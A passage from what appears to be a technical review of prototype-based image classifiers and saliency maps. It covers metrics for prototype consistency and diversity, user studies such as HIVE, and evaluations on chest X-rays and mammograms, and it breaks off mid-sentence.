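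We learn less from the experiment about the explanations of a normal ProtoViT, because its projection step searches only photographs of the right species, so no car part could become a prototype. The altered network's explanations are also faithful in one respect, because the network does compare birds with car parts and a user would see those parts. In one explanation, the eye of a least auklet matches a headlight with a score of 3.23 out of 4. Many other matches pair parts of the same colour, such as the blue of a lazuli bunting and the blue of a car. The network's similarity scores thus seem to depend on some visible properties but not on the kind of object a patch belongs to.

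Baniecki and Biecek draw the stronger conclusion that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". They argue that people tend to look for confirmation, so a reader who sees a black wing beside a black car door will find a reason for the match. A reader who sees two bird wings would find a reason even more easily, whether or not it was the network's. This argument applies to unaltered networks too, but the car experiment cannot measure how often their matches mislead people, because it used prototypes chosen to look wrong. Baniecki and Biecek also found that someone who controls the training can plant hidden triggers that change a prototype network's prediction without the explanation revealing the cause.

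### Does a prototype keep to one body part?

A prototype that matches heads in some photographs and feet in others has no clear meaning for a reader. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, measured how common this is. In a study called HIVE, people rated how alike the matched patches look, but Huang and colleagues wanted a measure that does not depend on subjective judgements, so they used the 15 body parts that workers had marked on every CUB photograph.

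For each test photograph of a prototype's species, they draw a box 72 pixels wide around the peak of the enlarged similarity map and note which body parts fall inside it. If at least one part appears in the box in 80% or more of the photographs, the prototype is consistent. The consistency score is the share of prototypes that pass:

S_con = (1/M) Σ_j 1[max_i a_ij ≥ 0.8]

Here M is the number of prototypes, a_ij is the share of photographs in which part i falls inside the box for prototype j, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a prototype's box contains the beak in 27 of 30 photographs, a_ij is 0.9 and the prototype is consistent. The stability score measures how often the box still contains exactly the same parts after random noise is added to the photograph. The ranges below cover five feature extractors.

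| Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5% | 19.8–28.9% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6% | 53.8–60.4% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5% | 55.3–62.7% |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1% | 58.2–67.5% |
| New network | 56.5–72.0% | 63.5–72.1% |

More than two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes fail the test. One inconsistent prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo matched the wing in some images, and the belly or feet in others. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of ProtoPNet's prototypes are not interpretable, and that a few well-chosen pictures are unreliable evidence of interpretability.

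Some of the failures may come from the boxes instead of the prototypes. The measure relies on the enlarged similarity map, which often misplaces a match. ProtoTree, the network with the lowest scores, also has standard pictures that often miss the bird altogether. The test would also fail a prototype for yellow feathers that appear on the breast in one pose and the back in another, although a person could easily understand it. A prototype that always lands on the head can pass even if the reader still doesn't know whether it responds to the red crown or the shape of the beak.

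The new network in the table changes ProtoPNet in two main ways. An extra loss compares how similar each pair of patches is in a deep layer, t_deep, with how similar the same pair is in a shallow layer, t_shallow, where receptive fields are small:

L_align = average over pairs of max(|t_deep − t_shallow| − 0.1, 0)

This encourages the deep layer to preserve information about where things are in the image. The other change makes each species' score depend only on its own prototypes. In ProtoPNet, a prototype for a chipping sparrow's wing is supposed to match that wing but not the nearly identical wing of a field sparrow, and Huang and colleagues think this conflict pushes prototypes away from the part they should represent.

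With ResNet-34, separating the species raised consistency from 52.9% to 67.5%, and the extra loss raised it to 70.6%. The original ProtoPNet scored 15.1%, so most of the total gain came from the 52.9% baseline's different similarity formula, its loss that keeps prototypes of the same species apart, and its new training settings.

### Colour, shape or texture?

A picture of a white pelican's head could stand for the white neck, the orange beak or the beak's shape. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, add text labels that say how much each of five properties matters. They alter a photograph to weaken or change one property at a time, and measure how far the similarity score falls at the same position:

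φ = g − ĝ

where g is the score for the original photograph and ĝ the score for the altered one. If shifting the colours lowers a prototype's score from 4.0 to 2.5, the importance of hue is 1.5. The other alterations reduce contrast, reduce saturation, warp the image in waves to change its shapes, and smooth away fine texture. Nauta and colleagues set the strength of each so that all five move the latent patches equally far on average. For a general description of a prototype, they average φ over all training photographs and give more weight to those that match it well:

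φ_global = Σ_k φ_k g_k / Σ_k g_k

Some of the labels contradict what a person would assume. One ProtoPNet prototype shows red webbed feet, but hue matters most and shape hardly at all. The test photographs of other species that matched it best showed red feet that were not webbed. Another prototype shows a red eye, but its best matches from other species had dark and light stripes around eyes that were not red. A third shows the green plumage of a spotted catbird, and it scored highly against a bird of a different colour because both had a dotted pattern. In these cases the two patches share a visible feature, but the reader would probably have named the wrong one.

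A prototype's general label can be wrong about a particular photograph. For one prototype, shape was the most important property overall, but some test photographs matched it because of hue, texture or contrast. The method therefore also gives each match its own set of labels.

The labels record what happened when someone altered the photograph and reran the network, so they are harder to dispute than a reader's guess. Their main weakness is that the alterations overlap, since smoothing texture can also blur an outline. Nauta and colleagues also report that the general labels hardly change when computed from test photographs instead of training photographs. However, they support this with very small p-values from a test of whether two averages differ, and such values normally indicate a difference.

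Ma and colleagues observe that "texture" is also a vague answer, because it does not say which texture. Their method, ProtoConcepts, represents each prototype by several training patches, and the reader has to work out what the patches have in common. On CUB it was about as accurate as ProtoPNet, with 77.9% against 78.0% on VGG-19. To test whether the extra pictures help, Ma and colleagues showed people the explanations for a network's two most probable species and asked which species the network had chosen. People who saw several pictures per prototype were right 62.1% of the time, and those who saw ProtoPNet's single pictures were right 51.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. The test used only ten photographs. It suggests that the extra pictures are informative, though people could have picked the right species without identifying the property that each prototype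 represents.

### Several prototypes for the same wing

ProtoPNet gives each species ten prototypes, but several may be near-duplicates, so ten good matches may amount to fewer than ten pieces of evidence. In one ProtoPNet, Nauta and colleagues found 63 pairs of prototypes within a species that were identical and another 93 that were nearly so. Most of the nearly identical pairs also had similar labels. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a species for which six of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes fall on almost the same wing pattern. Researchers call this prototype collapse, and three designs from 2026 are meant to prevent it.

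Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, trace the problem of near-identical prototypes to the way classifiers are trained. Late in training, the usual penalty for misclassification draws all the feature vectors of a class towards their average, an effect known as neural collapse. If the latent patches of a bird species all approach one vector, the prototypes that have to match them do too. This is an idealised limit, and a real network still represents a head and a wing somewhat differently, but it explains why a mild penalty on similar prototypes may not be enough to keep them distinct.

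Their network, AMP, therefore makes it impossible for two prototypes of a species to coincide. It arranges them as the columns of a matrix U and requires

UᵀU = I

which means that every prototype has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. The set of all such matrices is called a Stiefel manifold, and the training procedure moves only within it. The score for species c is

v_c = Σ_k σ_ck · max over patches z of (u_ck · z)²

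where u_ck is the k-th prototype and σ_ck is a weight that is never negative. Training pushes unneeded weights to exactly zero, and most bird photographs end up using three prototypes. Right angles between vectors do not stop two prototypes from peaking on the same part of the bird, so AMP also penalises overlap between their similarity maps.

On CUB, AMP reached a consistency of 76.8% and a stability of 49.2%. Without the right-angle requirement, these fell to 65.0% and 44.2%, and accuracy fell from 88.4% to 85.2%. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because Jia and colleagues report a consistency of 56.0% for the ordinary ProtoPNet, far above the 15.1% to 31.6% that Huang and colleagues found. They also report a lower stability for it than Huang and colleagues did. The two groups must have applied the measures under different conditions. One possible reason for the discrepancy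 is that AMP uses photographs 448 pixels wide, twice ProtoPNet's usual width.

Lin and Wright use attention to keep prototypes apart. Their network, DAPL, passes the latent patches through ten attention heads, each of which combines information from across the photograph in its own way. Each of a species' ten prototypes is compared with the output of only one head. An extra loss pushes the heads towards different patterns, and an optional one penalises matches on the background. They also propose two measures. Coverage combines the share of prototypes that fall on some marked body part with the share of parts that at least one prototype covers:

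Coverage = 2PR / (P + R)

If 8 of 10 prototypes fall on a part (P = 0.8) and together they cover 6 of 15 parts (R = 0.4), coverage is 0.53. Diversity starts at 1 and decreases when prototypes on the same part overlap or when most prototypes are on a few parts.

| Network | Coverage | Diversity | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.443 | 0.152 | 76.1% |
| PixPNet | 0.250 | 0.450 | 76.7% |
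| ProtoPShare | 0.594 | 0.184 | 74.4% |
| DAPL | 0.589 | 0.277 | 81.6% |
| DAPL with background penalty | 0.596 | 0.427 | 81.7% |

DAPL improves on ProtoPNet in every column. But more than half of the gain in diversity comes from the background penalty, which needs an outline of the bird in each training photograph. ProtoPShare, an older design that merges similar prototypes, has almost the same coverage as DAPL. On a dataset of manipulated faces, the background penalty lowered DAPL's coverage from 0.567 to 0.478. The attention heads also bring back the problem of locating a match, because they mix information from the whole photograph, while both measures assume that a match reflects the part of the photograph at its position.

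*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the prototypes in advance instead of having the network learn them. Each prototype is a separate coordinate axis, with five for each species, or 1,000 for CUB. As in PIP-Net, a softmax makes the channels compete for each patch, and the network keeps the highest value of each channel. OPAL then scales the list of 1,000 values to length 1. A species' logit is minus the distance from this list to the point at which that species' five channels are equal and the rest are zero. The distance is about 1.05 if only one of the five responds, and 0 if all five respond equally, so training rewards the network for finding five different pieces of evidence. OPAL classified 85.6% of CUB photographs correctly, compared with 84.2% for the same feature extractor without it. Carretero and colleagues report that it came second among prototype networks on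 consistency and stability.

DAPL keeps the projection step, so each of its prototypes is still a patch of a real photograph. AMP and OPAL achieve their separation by dropping this step. Their prototypes are directions in the latent space, and each match is shown beside training patches that activate that direction strongly. The scores don't depend on which patches are shown.

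## What people can do with each kind of explanation

Someone who sees a saliency map or a prototype match usually has a practical question, such as whether to accept the classifier's label. Researchers have tested how well explanations help with such questions, but their studies measure four different things:

- Preference: which explanation people like or say they understand.
- Trust: how readily people accept the classifier's predictions.
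- Error detection: whether people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones.
- Prediction of the model: whether people can tell which label the classifier chose.

Saliency maps and prototypes rank differently on these measures.

### HIVE

The main direct comparison is *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), which reports 19 studies with 950 people from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 in each. Most participants knew little about machine learning. Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet explained classifications of CUB's birds. BagNet scores small regions of an image separately and adds up the scores, so its heat map is part of its calculation. Kim and colleagues hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations rather than their knowledge of birds.

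In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph with the explanation for one prediction and said how confident they were that the prediction was right or wrong. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was correct. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy on the first task and 25% on the second. The last column of the table covers only photographs the classifier identified correctly.

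| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference | Correct species chosen from four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 | 33.8% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a claim one has already been given. For error detection, the difference between the first two columns matters most, and ProtoPNet did much better than Grad-CAM. But the result does not favour prototypes in general, because ProtoTree had the smallest difference and BagNet's heat maps did almost as well as ProtoPNet. Participants also varied so much that the 13.6-point gap between Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet on wrong predictions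 is only about 2.2 standard errors.

Participants scored highest on the distinction task with Grad-CAM, but their score fell to 26.4%, about the level of guessing, on photographs that the classifier got wrong. When participants saw the same kind of maps and were asked which species the classifier had predicted, they were right on 53.6% of these photographs. The maps apparently led people towards the classifier's choice even when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues report no figures for ProtoPNet or ProtoTree on wrong predictions in this task.

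Participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to the matched part of the photograph. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). ProtoPNet's scores are not comparable between images, so Kim and colleagues used a rank correlation, for which a negative value would indicate agreement. They found −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, neither statistically significant. But the reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are what these correlations would give with only ten data points. With so few, even a fairly strong relationship could go undetected, so the evidence of a mismatch is weaker for ProtoPNet than Kim and colleagues suggest.

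### Why the comparison is imperfect

After pilot studies, Kim and colleagues removed most of the technical detail from ProtoPNet's explanations and kept the matched pairs of patches. Participants therefore never used the sum of points, the part of ProtoPNet's decision that a person can check by hand. For ProtoTree, participants saw all but the last two of the network's decisions, then made those two themselves by judging whether each prototype was present. They understood how a decision tree works, since they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple one correctly.

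Each method also had its own interface. People in the ProtoPNet studies had to rate every match and took 13.6 minutes on average, compared with 6.9 minutes for Grad-CAM. Looking closely at each match may have made them more sceptical, which could explain some of ProtoPNet's advantage on wrong predictions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that HIVE covered only two prototype methods on one dataset, relied on fine-grained ratings, and showed prototypes as the default rectangles.

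HIVE cannot show whether any of the explanations was better than none, because the species names were hidden and a participant without an explanation would have had nothing to judge. Kim and colleagues also say that an ideal study would involve experts in a real application, as some studies with clinicians do.

### Judging whether a label is right

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether 320 lay participants could tell if a classifier's label for a photograph was right. All of them saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. A control group saw nothing else. Other groups also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from extremal perturbation (a method that searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score), or the three most similar training photographs with the predicted label.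 A final group also saw a map from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. A third of the photographs contained small alterations designed to fool the classifier.

| Information besides label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
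| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, similar photographs helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM did. If the classifier calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, three pictures of lorikeets make the mistake obvious. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with similar photographs than with no explanation. The wrong breed often looks almost the same as the right one, so the photographs can make the wrong label look correct.

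Most of the loss in accuracy came from the altered images. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on the unaltered dog photographs, weighting easy and hard cases by how often they occur. Teams of people and the classifier reached 82.9% when the explanation was a set of similar photographs, more than with any other explanation. An automatic rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence reached 81.1%. In a small extra study of machine learning researchers, six people who saw similar photographs averaged 76.7% on ImageNet, and five who saw Grad-CAM maps averaged 68.0%.

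The similar photographs in this study are post hoc explanations, like those of the twin systems that Keane and Kenny surveyed. The classifier did not use the photographs to make its decision. The results support showing people examples, but they provide little evidence about prototype networks in particular.

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, came closer by building classifiers that do use the examples they display. These find the 50 training photographs nearest to the new one, re-rank them by the similarity of five pairs of patches, and take the most common label among the top 20. The explanation shows up to five training photographs with boxes around the matched patches. The researchers compared two versions of these classifiers with a plain nearest-neighbour classifier, which shows whole photographs,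 and with an ordinary network without explanations. In all, 709 people judged whether labels were right, and half were wrong.

On CUB, users of the better patch version rejected 53.5% of the wrong labels, compared with 41.2% for people without an explanation and 33.2% for those who saw whole neighbouring photographs. The whole photographs seem to have misled people, since they are chosen to look like the new photograph whether or not its label is right. Users of the patch version also accepted fewer of the right labels than people without an explanation, 86.0% compared with 89.9%, but their overall accuracy was still higher, at 69.7% compared with 65.5%.

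The groups judged different classifiers on different photographs, so some of these differences may come from the difficulty of the images. In a more controlled comparison, Nguyen and colleagues kept the patch classifier and its training photographs but hid the boxes. Accuracy fell from 69.7% to 65.7%, so showing which parts matched helped by itself. This supports the idea behind ProtoPNet, although they did not test ProtoPNet because they had found its ten or more prototypes too dense for lay users.

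The advantage disappeared on ImageNet, where people without explanations did best, with 81.6%. People shown the two patch versions scored 77.2% and 78.9%, and those shown whole photographs scored 75.8%. Most people can recognise a toaster or a hen without help, so an explanation helps them less and can still lead them to accept the network's mistakes.

### Prototypes that fail to expose errors

Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, add prototypes to a network that is already trained. They train a matrix that rearranges the channels of the network's latent patches so that each channel responds more selectively, then adjust the final weights to cancel the change, so the network's predictions stay the same. The training images that activate a channel most serve as its prototypes. For each dataset, 60 people judged whether predictions were right. On CUB, they accepted more of the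 wrong predictions (70.6%) than of the right ones (61.1%). On ImageNet, they accepted 63.7% of the right predictions and 55.3% of the wrong ones.

Borycki and colleagues compare these results with HIVE's and with those of InfoDisent, an earlier prototype design that also starts from a pretrained network. InfoDisent's users accepted 80.7% of the right predictions on CUB and 57.3% of the wrong ones. The acceptance rate for right predictions minus the rate for wrong ones is 23.4 points for InfoDisent, 5.2 for Grad-CAM and −9.5 for EPIC. The figures come from separate studies, but they suggest that the choice of prototype design matters at least as much as the choice between prototypes and saliency maps.

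Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) found in *PROTOTEX* that the value of an explanation can also depend on the network's accuracy. Their network decides whether a sentence from a news article contains propaganda by measuring the sentence's distance from 20 prototypes. The explanation shows the training sentences closest to the five most influential prototypes. The researchers collected 540 responses to 20 sentences, half of which the network had misclassified. People were right 59% of the time without help and 44% of the time when shown five random training sentences, so irrelevant examples made them less accurate.

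Das and colleagues then selected subsets of the responses to simulate networks of different accuracy. When people saw both the prediction and the explanation, they were right 84% of the time if the network was always right, 67% if it was right three times in four, and 26% if it was always wrong. With a network that was right half the time, they did worse than without help.

No group saw the prediction without the explanation, so some of the 84% may come from people copying a correct label. When the network was always wrong, people who saw only the explanation were right 38% of the time, and adding the prediction reduced this to 26%, which suggests that they did copy.

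People can also act on a fault they notice in a prototype network by deleting prototypes. A saliency map has no equivalent part to delete. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes a study in which people used a tool to search a ProtoPNet's 1,509 prototypes and remove every one that clearly focused on a misleading patch. They could earn a $10 bonus by finding all the errors within 30 minutes. But deleting prototypes works only if their pictures reveal the fault. In Gautam and colleagues' experiment with stop signs, prototypes whose pictures looked clean still responded to the yellow square.

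### Predicting what the classifier will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output, including its mistakes. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. With each photograph, participants saw 12 similar training photographs and the network's results on them, including successes, misses and false alarms. Half the participants also saw relevance propagation maps for these examples. Nobody saw a map for the new photograph, so participants had to generalize from the examples.

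Participants who saw the maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not. The difference amounts to less than one photograph out of 14 and was barely significant (p = 0.045). The maps did not make people more confident. Across all groups, participants predicted correctly 79.4% of the time when the network had correctly found the animal, but 46.9% of the time when it had reported an animal that was not there and 36.7% when it had missed one. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%.

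Saliency maps changed what people paid attention to in a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues. The researchers asked participants which features the network responded to, and sorted the answers into features that a map could highlight, such as ears and legs, and general ones, such as colour and image quality. Features that a map could highlight made up 83.9% of the answers from people with maps and 54.6% from people without. This change may not always help. If a network fails in poor light, a user who has been looking at highlighted ears may be less likely to suspect the lighting.

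*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared saliency maps with examples on a similar task. Each of the 160 participants had to say which of two labels a classifier had chosen for a photograph. Some were ordinary photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly or incorrectly. Others were "natural adversarial" images, which are unaltered photographs that people recognise easily but a classifier confidently gets wrong. The example explanation consisted of four training photographs, two for each label, chosen by a program that models how a person would learn from them. The table shows a typical participant's chance of answering correctly, as implied by the paper's regression.

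| Explanation | Adversarial, classifier wrong | Ordinary, classifier wrong | Ordinary, classifier right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Saliency maps | 49% | 44% | 95% |
| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% |

On images the classifier got wrong, people without explanations did far worse than guessing because they assumed that the classifier would label the images as they did. Saliency maps partly corrected this assumption, probably by showing that the classifier was responding to an odd part of the picture. Examples helped less, and adding them to the maps didn't help further. Even with maps, people did only about as well as guessing on adversarial images.

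Both explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier when it was right. If a classifier is right on three out of four ordinary photographs, the table implies that people would predict it correctly about 80% of the time overall without explanations, 82% with maps and 74% with examples.

Participants had a different task in the 2021 study, in which similar photographs helped more than heat maps on ImageNet, so its result doesn't necessarily contradict this one. They knew the classifier's label and had to decide whether it fitted the picture, so photographs of the class were useful. Folke and colleagues' participants could usually see what the picture showed, but they needed information about the classifier. A heat map gives more of that than photographs of the two classes do.

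The examples in that study were whole photographs, not the stored parts of a prototype network. Results with actual prototypes are modest. Das and colleagues' participants correctly predicted the propaganda network's decision 50% of the time when shown its explanations and 43.3% of the time when shown random sentences. They did better when the network was right (57%) than when it was wrong (43%).

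Borycki and colleagues showed people explanations for a network's two most probable classes and asked which class the network had selected. On CUB, people were right 55.0% of the time with EPIC, compared with 50% for guessing. In other studies of the same task, people were right 60.0% of the time with PIP-Net, 64.7% with InfoDisent and 67.9% with LucidPPN, another prototype network. These scores are low for explanations designed to show why the network preferred one class.

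The most recent direct comparison with a saliency map is a small pilot from November 2026. Tomczyk and colleagues gave 33 people tasks based on HIVE's, again with birds. The table shows how often participants chose the correct species from four candidates and how often they predicted the network's decision.

| Method | Correct species chosen | Network's decision predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% |
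| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% |
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% |

People did best with IsoPartFormer, the network Tomczyk and colleagues designed, both at choosing the species and at predicting the network's output. The only significant difference they report is with PDiscoFormer, a transformer that classifies birds from parts it discovers itself. The percentages correspond to 99 answers per method, so IsoPartFormer led Grad-CAM by only three answers in choosing the species. ProtoViT tied with Grad-CAM on that task and led it by eight answers in predicting the network's output. HIVE had found a clear advantage for Grad-CAM over ProtoPNet in choosing the species, but that advantage may not hold over newer prototype networks.

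### Liking and trusting an explanation

HIVE's participants preferred a classifier with explanations to one without, and would accept somewhat lower accuracy to get them. After the task, they rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 on average, between "fair" and "good". The average fell to 3.5 once they learned their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better.

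Adding text can raise such ratings further. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) compared the same visual explanations with and without text from a language model. With the text, people rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher. These ratings measure how people felt, and more trust is an improvement only if people still reject a classifier's mistakes. HIVE's participants accepted most of the mistakes.

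Researchers who design prototypes often ask people whether the pictures make sense. *ProDG* (2026), which generates prototype images for existing networks, had participants rate from 1 to 5 how similar a prototype looked to the input and how well the prototypes in a row went together. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) instead asked people to guess the class from its prototypes, with ten classes to choose from. They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree, but they found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's completely useful for identifying the class. People can identify a class from a few clear pictures, so they can score high on this task even when many of the prototypes mean little to them.

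### Why these results do not measure faithfulness

The map of the most prominent object contained no information about the classifier, yet people judged labels about as accurately with it as with Grad-CAM. Their accuracy therefore does not measure how faithfully a map reflects the classifier's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg made the same point by imagining a highlighting system that improves people's decisions without reflecting the model's reasoning.

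Asking people to predict the network's output comes closer to testing faithfulness, because the correct answer depends on what the network did. But a caption that named the network's label would let people score perfectly without showing them how the network chose it. People can also predict well without any explanation. Participants in Folke and colleagues' study did so correctly for 97% of the photographs that the classifier got right.

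A faithful explanation may also fail to help. In Tomczyk and colleagues' removal test, IsoPartFormer's explanations were far more faithful than ProtoViT's. Yet people predicted only five more of IsoPartFormer's decisions than of ProtoViT's, out of 99 attempts for each network. Tomczyk and colleagues suggest that faithful explanations make a model's decisions easier to predict, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

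People's ratings of an explanation are an even worse test of its faithfulness because, as *AttributionLab* points out, a map that highlights the expected object looks right even if the network used something else. Automatic scores for how well a map covers the object have the same weakness, and they do not predict usefulness either. In the 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues, the scores' correlation with people's accuracy was at most 0.22 and close to zero in most cases.

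## Evidence from medical imaging

Researchers often propose prototype networks and saliency maps for medicine, where a doctor has to decide whether to act on a classifier's output. Experts can also outline disease on a medical image, so researchers can compare an explanation with their markings. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* gives the usual argument for heat maps, that they could show a physician whether a model relies on the same areas as a doctor or on irrelevant spots. But comparing an explanation with experts' markings only measures whether it agrees with doctors, and an explanation can do that without accurately showing how the model reached its decision.

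### Eight saliency methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to detect pneumonia and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The networks learned only from yes-or-no labels. The test images, 246 with pneumothorax and 601 with pneumonia, had outlines or boxes showing where the disease was.

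Arun and colleagues scored each saliency map by treating every pixel as a guess about whether disease was present there. At each cut-off for counting a pixel as highlighted, precision is the share of highlighted pixels that fall inside the marked region, and recall is the share of the region that the map highlights. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. The researchers compared the maps with a network trained on the markings, and with a single picture made by averaging the markings from other patients.

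| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of other patients' markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, a version of integrated gradients that scores whole regions, did significantly better than the averaged picture, which is the same for every patient. A map can therefore overlap the diseased area fairly well just because the disease tends to appear in the same part of the chest.

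They also scrambled the network's weights, as Adebayo and colleagues had done. A method passed if its maps of the same X-ray before and after scrambling were less alike than its maps of two different X-rays. XRAI, the best method for finding disease, failed on both pneumothorax and pneumonia, which placed it among the methods least sensitive to what the network had learned. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation passed on both. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad failed on pneumothorax, nearly the reverse of what Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018. The pass mark may be part of the reason, because it depends on how similar a method's maps of different patients are. If those maps already have little in common, scrambling can hardly produce maps that are less alike. SmoothGrad located pneumonia better with random weights than with trained ones.

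Arun and colleagues trained the same network twice and compared the two sets of maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM). On pneumothorax, the scores ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, while the outputs of two networks trained to locate the disease scored 0.976. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different pixels, so low scores do not prove that the maps are unfaithful. But when a hospital retrains its classifier, the maps could change even if the diagnoses do not.

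No method passed every test. Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to locate a disease train a network to do that. This is sensible advice, although such a network doesn't explain what a separate classifier relied on.

### Seven methods compared with radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) uses a more demanding comparison than the averaged markings. Two groups of radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on the same X-rays. The first group's outlines served as the correct answer, and the second group's showed how closely one expert can be expected to match another. Of the seven saliency methods tested, Grad-CAM on a network called DenseNet121 generally did best.

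They scored overlap as shared area divided by total area. On average, Grad-CAM's overlap with the correct outline was 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists (24.0% in the published version). They also recorded how often the map's highest point fell inside the correct outline, a test that ignores the exact borders. On this test, Grad-CAM was 29.4% worse than the radiologists. They counted only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so that missed diagnoses would not lower the maps' scores.

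The averages combine widely different results for individual findings. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1% higher for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Grad-CAM performed worst on small, elongated or irregular findings. Saporta and colleagues suspect that its coarse grid is the cause, since Grad-CAM enlarges a map of 14 by 14 cells to fit an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. Each cell then covers a square roughly 143 pixels on a side, which is too large to trace a thin tube.

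Radiologists do not fully agree with each other either. The average overlap between their outlines was highest for an enlarged heart, at 0.720. Two radiologists can identify the same finding but draw its border differently, so Saporta and colleagues suggest reporting both measures.

Maps also matched the outlines better when the network was more confident, but the rank correlation across all findings was weak (0.285). Saporta and colleagues suggest that maps may be safer to use with confident positive predictions, but conclude that the methods are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

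### When a map misses the disease

The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, meaning it would rank a random X-ray with a device above a random one without a device 96.9% of the time. But the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases, whereas the point radiologists chose did so more than 90% of the time.

Poor overlap could mean that the network recognised the devices but the map misplaced the evidence, or that the network relied on something else and the map showed this correctly. Saporta and colleagues point out that poor overlap does not show which fault occurred, and that both can occur together. They call it a "nightmare scenario" if doctors reject a sound network because of a bad map.

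Arun and colleagues give an example of how a faithful map could get a poor score. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the trapped air. A faithful map would then highlight the tube, much of which may lie outside the marked region. A pneumonia classifier might similarly use signs that the X-ray came from a portable machine, which suggests that the patient was already in hospital.

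Good overlap with doctors' markings doesn't prove that a map is faithful to the network either, as the averaged picture shows. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* tested maps against the network instead of doctors' markings, using a kind of insertion test on chest X-rays. The area under the curve was 0.735 for guided integrated gradients, 0.683 for a random mask and 0.594 for Grad-CAM. Yet Grad-CAM's maps had looked more focused, and a second version of the test, based on accuracy, matched that impression. The paper concludes that the first version should be used with caution. It is also possible that Grad-CAM's more focused maps left out pixels that the network used.

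### Teaching a prototype network where to look

Prototype networks can also rely on the wrong part of an image. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) began by applying ProtoPNet to mammograms (breast X-rays). Its accuracy was high, but its prototypes matched medically irrelevant regions. The team therefore designed a new network, IAIA-BL, whose training includes a radiologist's markings.

IAIA-BL classifies the margin, or edge, of a breast mass. A circumscribed margin is clearly defined, an indistinct one is fuzzy, and a spiculated one has thin spikes, which often indicate cancer. A radiologist marked the relevant part of the margin on only 30 images. For the other training images, the network used a rectangle that radiologists had drawn around the mass. A new loss term penalises matches outside these areas:

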